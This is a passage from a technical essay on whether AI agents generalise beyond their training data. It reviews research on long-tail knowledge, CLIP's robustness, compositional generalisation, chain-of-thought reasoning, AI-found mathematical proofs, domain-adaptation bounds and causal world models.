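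Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder by measuring the accuracy of people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. These readers were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

They also ran an experiment that the image study lacked. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data, and trained the model again from scratch. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, and about the same on those that had few. This is good evidence that the documents themselves caused the difference in accuracy.

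Kandpal and colleagues doubted that scale would solve the problem. Extrapolating from BLOOM models of different sizes, they estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the estimate deserves little weight as a prediction. The BLOOM models were also all trained on the same data, so the trend cannot show what different data would do. The researchers expected additional sources to help little, because the five text collections they examined mostly covered the same facts, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

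Looking facts up worked much better. Giving the models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer sharply raised their accuracy on rare facts, to above their accuracy on common ones. An ordinary search program that fetched three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts. An agent with a search tool therefore does not need to have memorised rare facts, provided that someone has written them down and the agent searches when it needs to.

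These measurements are from 2022, and today's models answer far more questions correctly, but the data are still imbalanced. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of later research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe web-scale text as steeply long-tailed and warn that common evaluations obscure how models perform in the tail. An average score can be high if most of the questions concern well-known facts. The tail is even harder to check for proprietary models. GPT-3's training data were not public, so Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate its counts from another dataset.

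### Coverage or generalisation?

CLIP became famous partly because it remained unusually accurate when the type of picture changed. A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs often fails on sketches of the same objects, but CLIP recognises many of them. Either CLIP had learned something more general about objects, or its training data already contained many sketches.

Comparing models on this point requires some care. Suppose one classifier scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on a shifted test set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted set, but it lost 14 points where the first lost only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure called *effective robustness* to separate the two effects. From 78 standard ImageNet models, they worked out a function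 $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. CLIP models lose about 6. If a CLIP model and a standard model both score 75% on ImageNet, they will score about 69% and 63% on ImageNetV2, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 6 points.

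Before CLIP, robustness gains like this were rare. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, many of them trained specifically to be robust. Only larger and more diverse training data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains on ImageNetV2-style shifts were mostly a point or two. But some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data were no more robust.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested possible causes of CLIP's advantage in robustness one at a time. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these photographs with their captions was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with simple labels. They then trained a model on 15 million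 varied Flickr images with almost no use of the captions, and it was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. Changing the wording of the labels or the training objective also made little difference, and earlier work had ruled out the number of images, which left the variety of the training images as the remaining explanation.

Varied training data could help in more than one way, including simply by covering the cases a model later meets. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported a result that points to coverage in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. CLIP read digitally printed text well but identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy test on which a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels did better. The researchers searched CLIP's 400 million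 training images and found almost none that resembled the digits. They concluded that CLIP largely avoids the problem of generalisation by training on so much that nearly everything is familiar, and they called it naive to assume that this will always work.

Two studies by overlapping teams then tried to measure how much of CLIP's success depends on having trained on images similar to the test images. The earlier one, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50% to 45%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches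 in the training data therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

Many less similar sketches remained in the data, however. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove all of them. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, then used these labels to train a classifier to sort the whole dataset. They kept only images that it could sort with about 98% precision. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the 2023 study's most heavily pruned dataset, around 11 million, were renditions.

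They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone and compared it with models trained on mixed datasets of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong type.

| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web dataset | 37.0% | 39.6% |
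| Photographs with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The proportion lost was similar for datasets from 4 million to 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold at larger scales. They describe CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to unfamiliar styles as an illusion.

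That is somewhat too strong, because learning from photographs evidently transfers to drawings to some extent. A model that had seen practically no sketches or paintings still scored 17.8%, whereas guessing among 200 categories would score 0.5%. A model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This is consistent with the 2023 result, in which CLIP seems to need sketches in its training data but not a close match for each test sketch. That study left open whether CLIP can combine photographs of dogs with sketches of cats to recognise a sketch of a dog.

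Later training can also undo some of the benefit of broad data. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet, it gained 9.2 points of accuracy there but lost nearly all of its effective robustness. Developers who fine-tune a broad model for a narrow job may therefore lose some of the reliability they chose it for.

Premise 2 is well supported for objects, picture styles and written facts. The evidence is much less direct for agents, which have to deal with whole histories. If single concepts have a long tail, histories presumably have a longer one, because many combine several uncommon things. But the experiments show that thin data in one area do less damage when the data around them are dense.

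### Coverage of good responses

Some researchers use "coverage" to describe the trained model rather than its data. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study whether a pretrained language model assigns enough probability to good responses, even if other responses are more likely.

This matters because developers often let a model try more than once, a method called Best-of-$N$. If a coding model writes a correct patch with probability $p$, the probability of at least one correct patch in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 1%, that probability is 63% for a hundred attempts and 99% for five hundred. When $p$ is one in a million, it is about 0.01% for a hundred attempts. The method also needs a way to pick out the correct patch, such as running a set of tests.

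Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the data, and let $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives it. Chen and colleagues define the *coverage profile* as

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right],$$

where the prompts and responses come from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. If a certain fix makes up 10% of the responses to a prompt in the data but the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the ratio is 100. The model misses this fix at $N = 50$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-$N$ to work well.

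Developers more often judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the real text is, on average, under the model. This average can improve while some good responses become almost impossible. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a closely related average kept improving during training even when the coverage profile got worse. For large $N$, the coverage profile better predicted whether repeated attempts would succeed.

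Reinforcement learning after pretraining has a similar requirement. The model generates responses, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. If the model practically never generates a good response, there is nothing to reward. Chen and colleagues note that researchers understand this requirement less well than the one for Best-of-$N$, but it helps to explain why pretraining can limit what fine-tuning achieves.

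Chen and colleagues assume that the pretraining data include good responses to the task with reasonable probability, and they see little hope for the model otherwise. Their guarantees also concern the average case. If an event happens once in 10,000 cases, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and a model that simply matches the observed frequencies will then give the event zero probability. Yet the coverage profile is only 0.0001 for every $N$, which is nearly perfect. That may be good enough for a model that answers trivia questions, but if the event is a child running into the road, a car that gives it zero probability will not predict it however many samples it draws.

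Repeated sampling is also more useful to agents that can test their options before committing to one. A software agent can write a hundred patches, test them all and submit the one that passes. A self-driving car can generate a hundred ways past a lane closure, but it can drive only one, and it has to choose without trying the others first.

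## Whether models can recombine what they have learned

Premise 3 is that an agent often acts wrongly in situations its training data barely cover. The most serious objection is that models can handle new combinations of familiar parts, just as a person can recognise a pink elephant without having seen one before. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalisation*.

Suppose a network must name the colour and shape of the object in a picture. There are three colours and three shapes, and the training pictures show six of the nine combinations.

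| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | shown | shown | – |
| **Blue** | – | shown | shown |
| **Green** | shown | – | shown |

A network that has learned to classify colour and shape separately will recognise a red triangle even if it saw none in training. But other rules fit the training pictures equally well. None of the red objects in them is a triangle, so a network can learn to treat redness as evidence against "triangle". It can then label every training combination correctly and still get the red triangle wrong.

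### More pictures or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ran experiments of this kind on several sets of pictures, including coloured handwritten digits and simple three-dimensional shapes. Each object has two properties with $n$ possible values each, and the training pictures pair each value with $k$ values of the other property. Training therefore covers $nk$ of the $n^2$ combinations, and the test uses the other $n(n-k)$. The table above has $n = 3$ and $k = 2$.

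With these settings, image networks trained from scratch were almost 100% accurate on the combinations they had trained on. Uselis and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations, although in every dataset it fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one property. If anything, these figures understate the drops, because the researchers chose the version of each network that scored best on the test itself.

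Accuracy on the handwritten digits fell by about 78%, to below the 33% expected from guessing. As in the example, this is probably because the test digits appeared in colours they had never had in training, so relying on colour led to wrong answers.

More pictures of the same combinations helped little. With $n = 3$ and $k = 1$, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% even with four times as many pictures. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of pictures can show which label belongs to the colour and which to the shape.

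Training on more varied combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. Networks that trained on fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. Those that trained on 25% to 75% reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and those that trained on more than 75% passed 90% on most of the datasets.

The networks' internal representations changed as well. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, $u$. With enough variety, this list came close to a sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape:

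$$u_{\text{green circle}} = u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{circle}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues call such a representation *linearly factored*. It lets a network work out an unseen combination from familiar ones, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier table of safe speeds:

$$u_{\text{green circle}} = u_{\text{green square}} - u_{\text{red square}} + u_{\text{red circle}}.$$

They proved that if the representation has exactly this form and the parts are sufficiently distinct, a model that has seen each value in two combinations can recognise all the other combinations. But their networks acquired a strongly linear representation only after training on more than about 75% of the combinations. For the lane closures, with ten factors of five values each, that would be about 7.3 million cases.

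Pretraining might supply the right representation, so Uselis and colleagues also trained classifiers on top of CLIP and DINOv2, a model that learns from images without captions. With two combinations per value, the better of the two models exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset but did worse on other properties. CLIP was best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. Both still improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations. Web-scale pretraining seems to give models part of this structure, and more of it for some properties than others.

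### Why another study found that scale works

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They built artificial tasks from a set of modules, each a grid of numbers. Every task adds a few modules together to make a small network, and the learner must predict that network's output from its input and a description of the modules used.

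Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks learned to handle combinations they had not seen in training. Performance improved with the number of training tasks and the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers described the tasks to the networks in six ways, including plain language and worked examples, and under all six, predictions for new combinations explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs.

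They also proved that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising each combination would take exponentially more neurons, which may be why large networks learn the general solution. The proof does not guarantee that training will produce that solution.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Uselis and colleagues added pictures of the same combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. Adding combinations helped in both studies, while adding only pictures barely helped.

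Models needed to see most of the combinations in training in one study but only a small share in the other, probably in part because the number of combinations seen matters more than the share. If each of a million tasks uses five of 20 modules, 1% of the tasks still includes each module in about 2,500 combinations. In a three-by-three grid of colours and shapes, each colour can appear with at most three shapes.

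A robot experiment gave a similar result. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Whatever the size of its vocabulary, it practised a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it succeeded at 85% of the commands it had not practised. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it succeeded at only 29%.

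The two studies also gave their learners different information. Redhardt and colleagues gave their learners the modules each task used, whereas an image network has to infer colour and shape from the pixels. A driverless car is in the image network's harder position, because it isn't given a list of the factors in a scene.

Redhardt and colleagues also found that networks failed if a module never appeared in training, or if some modules appeared only with each other and never with the rest. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, but making a few especially rare noticeably reduced performance on new combinations. Web data have many rare parts, as the counts of concepts in captioned images showed. So recombination can let an agent handle situations it has never seen as a whole, but the agent still needs plenty of examples of each part. A self-driving car that has often met police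 officers, barrels and snow might cope the first time an officer directs it past barrels in snow. But if it has hardly ever seen an officer's hand signals, it may go wrong at every road closure that includes them.

### Counting combinations of skills

Early tests on language were discouraging. In *-CFQ, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to turn questions about films into database queries. Even after nearly 900,000 training examples, the error rate was about ten times as high on questions that combined familiar rules in moderately unfamiliar ways as on questions with familiar combinations. But more data continued to help, and the networks were small and had trained only on this task.

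Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, gave a reason to expect more from large models. They treat understanding a passage as a matter of applying several skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. Their argument begins with a count. Suppose there are 10,000 skills. The number of possible sets of four is

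$$\binom{10{,}000}{4} \approx 4 \times 10^{14}.$$

A corpus of ten trillion words contains 100 billion passages of 100 words. If each passage calls for four skills, the corpus covers at most 0.024% of the possible combinations of four skills. A model that is competent with even 10% of these combinations must have learned to handle more than 99% of that 10% without seeing an example of them.

The count does not prove that any model has such competence, so Arora and Goyal argue for it from *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers increase its size and data. They assume that the skills in each passage are a random selection. Under that assumption, a model that makes mistakes on only a few passages cannot have a high error rate on very many skills or sets of skills. They conclude that scaling a model up tenfold, which roughly halves its avoidable prediction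 error, makes it at least as good with pairs of skills as it was with single skills, and that another tenfold increase does the same for sets of four.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption of random draws. Writers use some skills together habitually and others almost never, so the combinations missing from a corpus may not be missing by chance, and may also be the difficult ones. Arora and Goyal also note that their measure of competence, which applies only to passages from the training distribution, does not capture performance when the distribution changes. Their argument therefore covers new combinations that could easily have been in the data, but not a change in the kinds of text or situations that a model encounters.

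*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots can recombine skills by asking them to write a few sentences on a random topic that illustrated $k$ randomly chosen skills. One request was for a short text about duelling that used self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. With 101 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.9 billion possible requests when $k = 5$. GPT-4 often managed five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated from the rarity of the skills and topics that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers used a combination absent from its training data, and that most of its correct six-skill answers did.

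This is good evidence that a language model can go beyond the combinations in its training data, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the task is easier than an agent's, because the model can invent any scene in which the skills fit together, whereas an agent has to deal with the situation it is in.

### Reasoning one step at a time

Language models can also combine what they know by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. A model that can translate English into French and French into German could then translate English into German without having trained on that pair. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analysed this situation mathematically. If a new task takes $T$ steps and the model's expected error on step $i$ is $R_i$, they proved that its expected error on the whole task satisfies

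$$R_{\text{task}} \leq c \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where $c$ depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. The whole task may be completely new, provided that every step is familiar and that the text so far contains everything the next step requires. If the steps themselves differ from those in training, the bound acquires an extra term for each one. The sum can also grow with every step, and Liang and colleagues constructed a task in which it really does, because every mistake carries through to the final answer.

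The best-known experiment on the other side comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models learned two operations. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The researchers trained the models on three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row, then tested them on the fourth.

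The models solved 100% of the familiar problems and 0.01% of the new ones. In this test they wrote the right intermediate steps and then gave a wrong answer. In another test, models trained on the two operations in one order were asked to apply them in the reverse order, which happens to produce the same string. They gave right answers with wrong steps. The models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

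Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, replied that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to be evidence about models that reason well. He also argued that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning, which involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. Finally, he objected that the paper doesn't compare the model with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

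The later version of the paper partly answers the point about size. It reports the same trends in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the letter puzzles. The comparison with people matters for whether models "really" reason, but much less for whether an agent will act correctly. But Goedecke is right that the task is narrow, and this may explain the result. With two operations there are only four pairs, so a model can easily memorise the three it sees, and training puts little pressure on it to learn a general rule. The studies of images and modules suggest that a model of any size would fail here.

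Zhao and colleagues found that performance on the new combination recovered quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. This helps developers who know what their model will face, but developers often don't know that in an open environment.

### Training models to combine skills

Several later experiments used more varied tasks and studied reinforcement learning. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 24 string operations and 10 ways of passing results between them. They trained a model on worked examples with three steps, then applied one of two kinds of reinforcement learning and tested it on unseen combinations with four steps.

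| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on unseen four-step tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| On single operations | 14.8% |
| On three-step combinations | 42.6% |

Practising operations in combination helped much more than practising them in isolation. When Kong and colleagues removed eight operations from the reinforcement learning and then restored them in isolation, the model remained poor at longer tasks that used them. Its performance on those tasks largely recovered when they restored the operations in combination.

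*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same with chained arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if its earlier training had included some two-part examples. The paper notes that another team taught a model that had only the separate skills to combine them, so the requirement may not be universal. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

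Even then, some kinds of combination are still difficult. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to solve larger puzzles than those in training and to build expressions of shapes they had not seen. But they remained weak at one family of lopsided expressions, even when these had no more layers than the ones they could handle.

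So models can learn to recombine, and the ability seems to come from practice on varied combinations. This weakens premise 3 without refuting it. A score of 43% or 69% on unseen combinations shows real generalisation, but an agent that failed so often would not be dependable.

Developers can also leave some of the recombination to ordinary software. A *harness* is the program around a model that controls what text the model receives and carries out the model's actions. Most harnesses feed the agent's whole history back to the model at every step, so a long task produces inputs unlike any in training. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studied a harness that stores the long input separately. The main model writes code to split up the input and sends short pieces to fresh copies of a model. Each copy receives a familiar kind of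 request even when the overall task is new.

Zhang and colleagues trained this system on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its scores on the long versions closely followed its scores in training. The same model without the harness often scored higher on the short tasks but did much worse on the long ones. The harness also transferred to new subjects, for example from judging the style of essays to comparing mathematical problems.

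The method depends on splitting a task into pieces that a model can solve separately. This is easy for labelling thousands of short questions, but harder when the factors interact. For example, a self-driving car deciding whether to cross a solid line must consider a worker's gesture, the oncoming traffic and the position of the cones together.

### What new mathematics shows

In 2025, models still seemed unable to do much more than recombine what they had learned. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and often raised their accuracy on each skill above 69%, but the models mostly failed at problems that required two skills together. On problems that called for a new kind of solution, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

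The strongest systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

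No training corpus contained these proofs, so the models cannot have retrieved them whole. That rules out the strongest version of the coverage argument, that a model can only reproduce what it has seen, but it doesn't establish how new the ideas were. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof can also be new as a whole even if each step uses a known technique or rule of inference. Liang and colleagues' theorem describes this case.

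Researchers disagree about how the models do it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, combining plausible steps from a vast store of examples. His group found that replacing a model's correct written steps with irrelevant ones did not reduce its accuracy on a formal reasoning task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model reasons as a person would, and that some earlier failures came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. This disagreement matters less for the coverage argument, because combining known steps into a new and correct proof is itself compositional generalisation.

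Success in mathematics may not carry over to agents that act in the world, because mathematics allows many attempts. As with the coding patches described earlier, 10,000 independent attempts are almost certain to include a success even if each has only one chance in 1,000. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step, can then find a successful attempt. An agent with the same ability but only one attempt would fail 999 times out of 1,000. A spectacular result can therefore come from a system that usually fails, and judging its reliability requires knowing how many problems it attempted and how often it failed.

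The checker also stops errors from accumulating. One bad step in a chain of 500 can ruin the result, but the checker rejects the proof before anyone relies on it. Bubeck says the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning without such a program, so the best models do not always need one while they work. They still benefit from checking, because training can automatically reward correct answers in mathematics and code, and mathematicians can examine a finished proof for as long as they like.

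At a lane closure, no program can check whether the car has understood the worker's gesture, and by the time the result is clear the car has already moved. The rules are also incomplete, and some relevant facts, such as what the worker intends, are hidden. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues in Quanta Magazine that people need systems to be right for the right reasons if they are to trust them where answers are hard to verify. Her research found models solving visual puzzles by superficial shortcuts. A shortcut that leads to a false proof is harmless because a proof checker rejects the proof, but without such a check, a shortcut like "red objects are never triangles" can go unnoticed until a red triangle appears.

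Software agents fall between these cases. They can test patches on a copy of the program, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to check, and some actions cannot be tried on a copy first. An agent that deletes a customer's only database, for example, cannot go back and try another approach, as it could after a failed proof.

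## What theory says an agent needs in order to handle every shift

The experiments on recombination measure how often specific models succeed at specific unfamiliar tasks, so they cannot guarantee that an agent will cope with a situation nobody tested. Several researchers have tried to prove what such a guarantee would require.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to yes-or-no classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user.

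As before, $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in use. Let $\epsilon_P(h)$ and $\epsilon_Q(h)$ be a model's error rates under each. The developers pick the model $h$ from a class $H$, such as all possible settings of one network's parameters. Leaving sampling error aside,

$$\epsilon_Q(h) \leq \epsilon_P(h) + D + \lambda.$$

The divergence term $D$ measures how different $P$ and $Q$ look to the models in $H$. Any two models disagree on some share of the inputs in training and some share in use, and $D$ is the largest gap between those shares that any pair can produce:

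$$D = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| P[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - Q[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \right|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error $\epsilon_P(h^*) + \epsilon_Q(h^*)$ of the best joint model $h^*$, the model in $H$ that minimises this sum.

The proof is short. If $h$ makes a mistake on an input from $Q$, then either $h^*$ makes the same mistake or the two models disagree. So $\epsilon_Q(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_Q(h^*)$ plus the rate at which they disagree in use. That rate is at most $D$ higher than in training. In training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\epsilon_P(h) + \epsilon_P(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

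Suppose the spam filter is wrong about 2% of the old users' email, $D$ is 3%, and some other filter would be wrong about only 1% of the old users' email and 1% of the new user's, so that $\lambda$ is 2%. The first filter will then be wrong about at most 7% of the new user's email.

Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled email by training a classifier to tell the old messages from the new ones and measuring its accuracy. Estimating $\lambda$ also requires the right answers for the new user. For example, if a software tool silently changes what it calculates, the agent's inputs may look exactly as before, so $D$ is zero, but no single model is right both before and after the change. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces $\lambda$ with the distance between the old and new labelling rules, which is easier to interpret but also depends on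 the unknown answers.

### Why the bound guarantees little in an open environment

Developers of an agent for an open environment have no representative sample from $Q$, labelled or unlabelled, so they cannot calculate $D$ or $\lambda$.

Even with a sample, $D$ is large for flexible models. Suppose 5% of the inputs in use lie outside the support of $P$. A flexible enough class contains two models that agree on every possible training input and disagree on all of that 5%, so $D$ is at least 0.05. In effect, the bound allows for the model getting every such input wrong. It is no tighter for a network that generalises sensibly, because the class also contains networks that do not.

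The full bound also includes a term for sampling error, which grows with the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. With a VC dimension of one million, getting this term below 0.1 would take about 80 billion unlabelled samples from each distribution. Foundation models have billions of parameters, and a network's VC dimension generally grows faster than its number of parameters.

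Later bounds have much the same problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that 22 contained a term that cannot be estimated without labels from the new setting. They calculated four bounds for networks that classified handwritten digits and X-rays. All four were above 100% error, which no model can exceed. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them. But the test was favourable, because the right answer for each input stayed the same and every input could also have occurred in training, neither of which is guaranteed in an open environment.

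*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that if the inputs are not similar or no good joint model exists, no method that lacks labels from the new setting can guarantee success, even under covariate shift. It also showed that reweighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, can greatly improve results on one task and badly harm them on another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable training data. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) eliminates the training-error term from a bound of this type, but $\lambda$ remains unavoidable in the worst case.

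These results support a narrower conclusion than premise 3. The bound shows that a model will do well if all three terms are small, but not that it will do badly if they are large. CLIP models trained without sketches still recognised sketches far more accurately than chance, though no bound of this kind would have guaranteed it. The impossibility theorems show that some task exists on which a given method fails, but that task may be nothing like the tasks an agent meets.

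### Two worlds with the same data

The bound does not account for what causes a shift. Many shifts begin when somebody changes one part of an agent's surroundings and other parts change in response. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to act well after such changes.

Suppose a software agent decides whether to publish a new version of a program. It can see whether the server's memory is full, but not whether the server's background jobs are failing. Years of logs show these frequencies:

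| | Jobs succeed | Jobs fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory free** | 40% | 10% |
| **Memory full** | 10% | 40% |

Publishing while jobs are failing incurs a loss of 100, and delaying incurs a loss of 30 whether or not they are failing. When the memory is free, jobs are failing 10/50 = 20% of the time. Publishing then has an expected loss of 20, which is less than the loss from delaying, so the agent should publish.

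Two arrangements of causes and effects could have produced this table. Full memory could make jobs fail, or failing jobs could leave behind data that fill the memory. The agent should act the same way in either case as long as nobody interferes.

Now an engineer empties the memory, whatever state it was in. In the first world, this lowers the failure rate to 20%, so the agent should publish. In the second, it has no effect, and jobs still fail 50% of the time. Publishing there has an expected loss of 50, so the agent should delay. More logs of the same kind would not help the agent tell which world it is in, because both worlds produce the same logs.

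### What a robust agent must have learned

A *causal model* describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. It therefore predicts the results of interventions as well as what usually occurs together. An agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls below the best expected payoff available.

Richens and Everitt considered *local interventions*, which set a variable to some value or alter it by a rule that ignores the other variables. Examples include emptying the memory and shifting an object's position in an image. They proved that if an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. With zero regret, the reconstruction is exact. For small $\delta$, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion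 to $\delta$, and some weak causal links may be missing.

The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of values and that the list of variables includes every common cause of the others, although the agent need not observe them all. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which leaves out those where probabilities happen to cancel exactly. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. This strengthens the result, because coping with unannounced changes takes at least as much knowledge.

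A more restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its payoff. This is reasonable for a classifier but for hardly any agent that drives or edits files. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the result that does not need this assumption.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose we want to know the rate $p$ at which jobs fail after somebody empties the memory, but we can see only the agent's decisions. In the second world, the agent delays after this intervention but publishes if somebody repairs the jobs directly.

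We now tell the agent that the first intervention happened with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$. Publishing has an expected cost of $100qp$, so an agent with no regret switches from publishing to delaying when

$$100qp = 30, \quad \text{or} \quad p = 0.3/q.$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.6$, then $p$ must be 0.5. Repeating the procedure with the memory forced to be full also gives 0.5, so memory has no effect on the jobs. In the first world, the same method would give 0.2 and 0.8. The full proof works backwards from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

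An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If it can lose up to 5, it might switch anywhere between $q = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, so the estimate of $p$ could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.60. If it can lose up to 20, it can publish in both worlds after the engineer empties the memory, without knowing which world it is in.

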